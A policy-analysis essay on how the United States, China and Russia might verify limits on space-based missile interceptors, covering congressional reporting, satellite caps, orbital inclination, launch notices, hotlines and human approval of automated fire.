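The United States and China held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Orbital interceptors carry no nuclear warheads, so the agreement does not cover them, even though a mistaken shot could affect whether the other government uses nuclear weapons.

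The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen could address this gap. As a modest first step, each government could state that no automated action by its missile defences would by itself trigger preparations for a nuclear launch. The governments could not verify each other's statements, but each would have to check whether its own procedures were consistent with what it had said.

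### What Congress requires

Congress can demand information that foreign governments cannot obtain. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

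None of these provisions requires a person to approve an interception. The Pentagon might also omit interceptors from the yearly reports on the grounds that their targets are not people. General procurement law requires operational testing before a major weapon enters full-rate production, but it sets no maximum rate of wrongful engagement.

Oversight of Golden Dome has focused on progress and money. Liang (2025) reports in *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2026 act proposed annual briefings on the programme's progress and costs. Liang also reports that the Pentagon had not given Congress the usual budget documents for parts funded through reconciliation, including the orbital interceptors. Such briefings could easily leave out who is allowed to switch on automatic fire.

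Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that the Pentagon could buy the software and rehearsals it needs through existing contracts but is not required to. Congress could impose that requirement by withholding production money until the software had run silently on real launches for a set period and the Pentagon had reported every shot the software would have fired. Staff with security clearances could then compare the report with the logs. This would be a much stronger check than any treaty is likely to provide, though it would reassure American legislators more than Chinese planners.

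### Capping the number of interceptors

Foreign governments can check compliance with physical limits more easily than with limits on software. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation. New START, which expired in February 2026, banned interference with the satellites used for such checks. A new agreement would need to restore that ban.

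Russia and China can track satellites large enough to carry interceptors, so they could easily check a cap on the total number of satellites. Counting interceptors is harder because a single satellite might carry several, and an interceptor could be difficult to distinguish from an ordinary communications satellite. Stein and colleagues note that many advocates expect satellites carrying interceptors to be similar in size and weight to those of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, which has about 10,500 in orbit. Inspectors could examine satellites before launch, but the Pentagon would be reluctant to show them its designs.

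A cap on the number of interceptors would also have to limit each one's reach. Wright designed the 2,490 kg satellite to allow 30 seconds for a decision. By his equations, it could reach about 710 km if it fired immediately, compared with about 510 km for the 855 kg version. Each heavier satellite could therefore cover about twice the area, so replacing the lighter ones would have much the same effect as doubling their number.

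Cheating by launching more satellites would take time. Doubling Wright's constellation of 2,000 lighter satellites would require launching another 1,700 tonnes. At 17.5 tonnes a launch, that would take nearly 100 Falcon 9 flights, or about eight months at the rocket's current launch rate. Other countries would see the build-up and could respond. SpaceX's Starship would shorten the warning, since at 100 tonnes a launch it would need only about 17 flights.

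A cap of around 2,000 lighter satellites would let the United States engage roughly one fast-burning missile at a time from any covered area. Under this cap, China would be confident that a large retaliatory salvo would get through, but not that a few surviving missiles would if launched one by one. China could reduce that weakness by ensuring its surviving forces could launch together.

### Orbits that leave some launch areas uncovered

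A satellite's orbit is easier to verify than its purpose. Anyone who tracks a satellite for a short time can measure its orbit's inclination, or tilt relative to the equator, which determines the highest latitude the satellite passes over. If the United States agreed to keep its interceptors below 43 degrees latitude, a sideways reach of about 500 km would let them defend areas up to about 47.5 degrees.

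| Launch area | Northernmost latitude, from Stein and colleagues | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 42.9°N | Yes |
| China's Hami silo field | 42.45°N | Yes |
| Russia's Uzhur silo field | 55.4°N | No |

This limit would help Russia but not China, because no inclination could cover all of North Korea without also covering the Hami silos. North Korea's northern edge and Hami are only about 50 km apart in latitude, and the Earth's rotation carries both beneath the same orbits.

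The United States might accept the limit because lower orbits would concentrate the interceptors where they are most useful against North Korea. But it would give up the ability to intercept missiles from Russian silos during boost, including any launched by accident. That would conflict with Trump's order to defend against peer adversaries.

Breaking the agreement by moving the satellites far enough north to cover Uzhur would require a change in velocity of about 1 km/s. Small electric thrusters might manage this over weeks or months, but other countries could watch the orbits change. The interceptor's main rocket could do it faster, but it could not then be used to intercept a missile.

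### Notifying others of launches

The United States and Russia still have a 1988 agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests. The voluntary 2002 Hague Code of Conduct also covers space launches, but China and North Korea have not joined it. China gave the United States some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, which suggests that it would not object in principle to giving such notice.

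A wider launch-notification agreement could cover commercial satellite launches, including those from trucks, and require notices in a standard format that fire-control software could read. If countries announced 90% of the harmless launches that might otherwise look threatening, the software would have to classify only the other 10% without a notice.

Outsiders can easily check whether a launch matches the announced time and place, but not whether the interceptors' software takes the notice into account. The notification system is also weakest in a crisis, when a government replacing a lost military satellite may be least willing to announce its plans. A rule that allowed late notices, for example only an hour before launch, would then be more useful than one that treated every late notice as suspicious.

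### A hotline for wrongful engagements

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A 1971 agreement also requires them to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A new agreement could also cover mistaken interceptions and include China.

Both sides could test the hotline every day to confirm that it worked, but neither could make the other answer. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

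The interceptor's flight would last only about two minutes, so a call would almost certainly come after the collision. The American officer would need something more persuasive than an assurance that the shot was a mistake. The United States could, for example, give other governments a digital fingerprint of the firing rules beforehand, without showing them the rules. If it released the rules after an accident, those governments could check that nobody had rewritten them to fit the explanation, but not that the satellites had been using those rules.

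### Promising human approval

A promise that a person will approve every shot would be the hardest of these measures to verify. Inspectors could watch an officer press a button in a control room, but the software might be able to fire without that approval. Even if they inspected the software fully, their findings would be out of date after the next update.

Other states could use satellites to time the gap between the target's launch and the interceptor's departure in flight tests, which would give some evidence of whether a person decided to fire. If an interceptor left within a second of the first firing solution, nobody could have made a considered decision about that shot. A delay of 30 seconds would not show that someone had, because software can be programmed to wait.

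The hardware would be better evidence of whether the promise was practical. If the Pentagon deployed satellites that could cover their targets only by firing immediately, American commanders would have a strong reason to abandon human approval in a crisis. Heavier satellites or a larger constellation would leave time for a decision. But they would also be more capable if they fired automatically, so China might reasonably object to them even though they would make the promise easier to keep.
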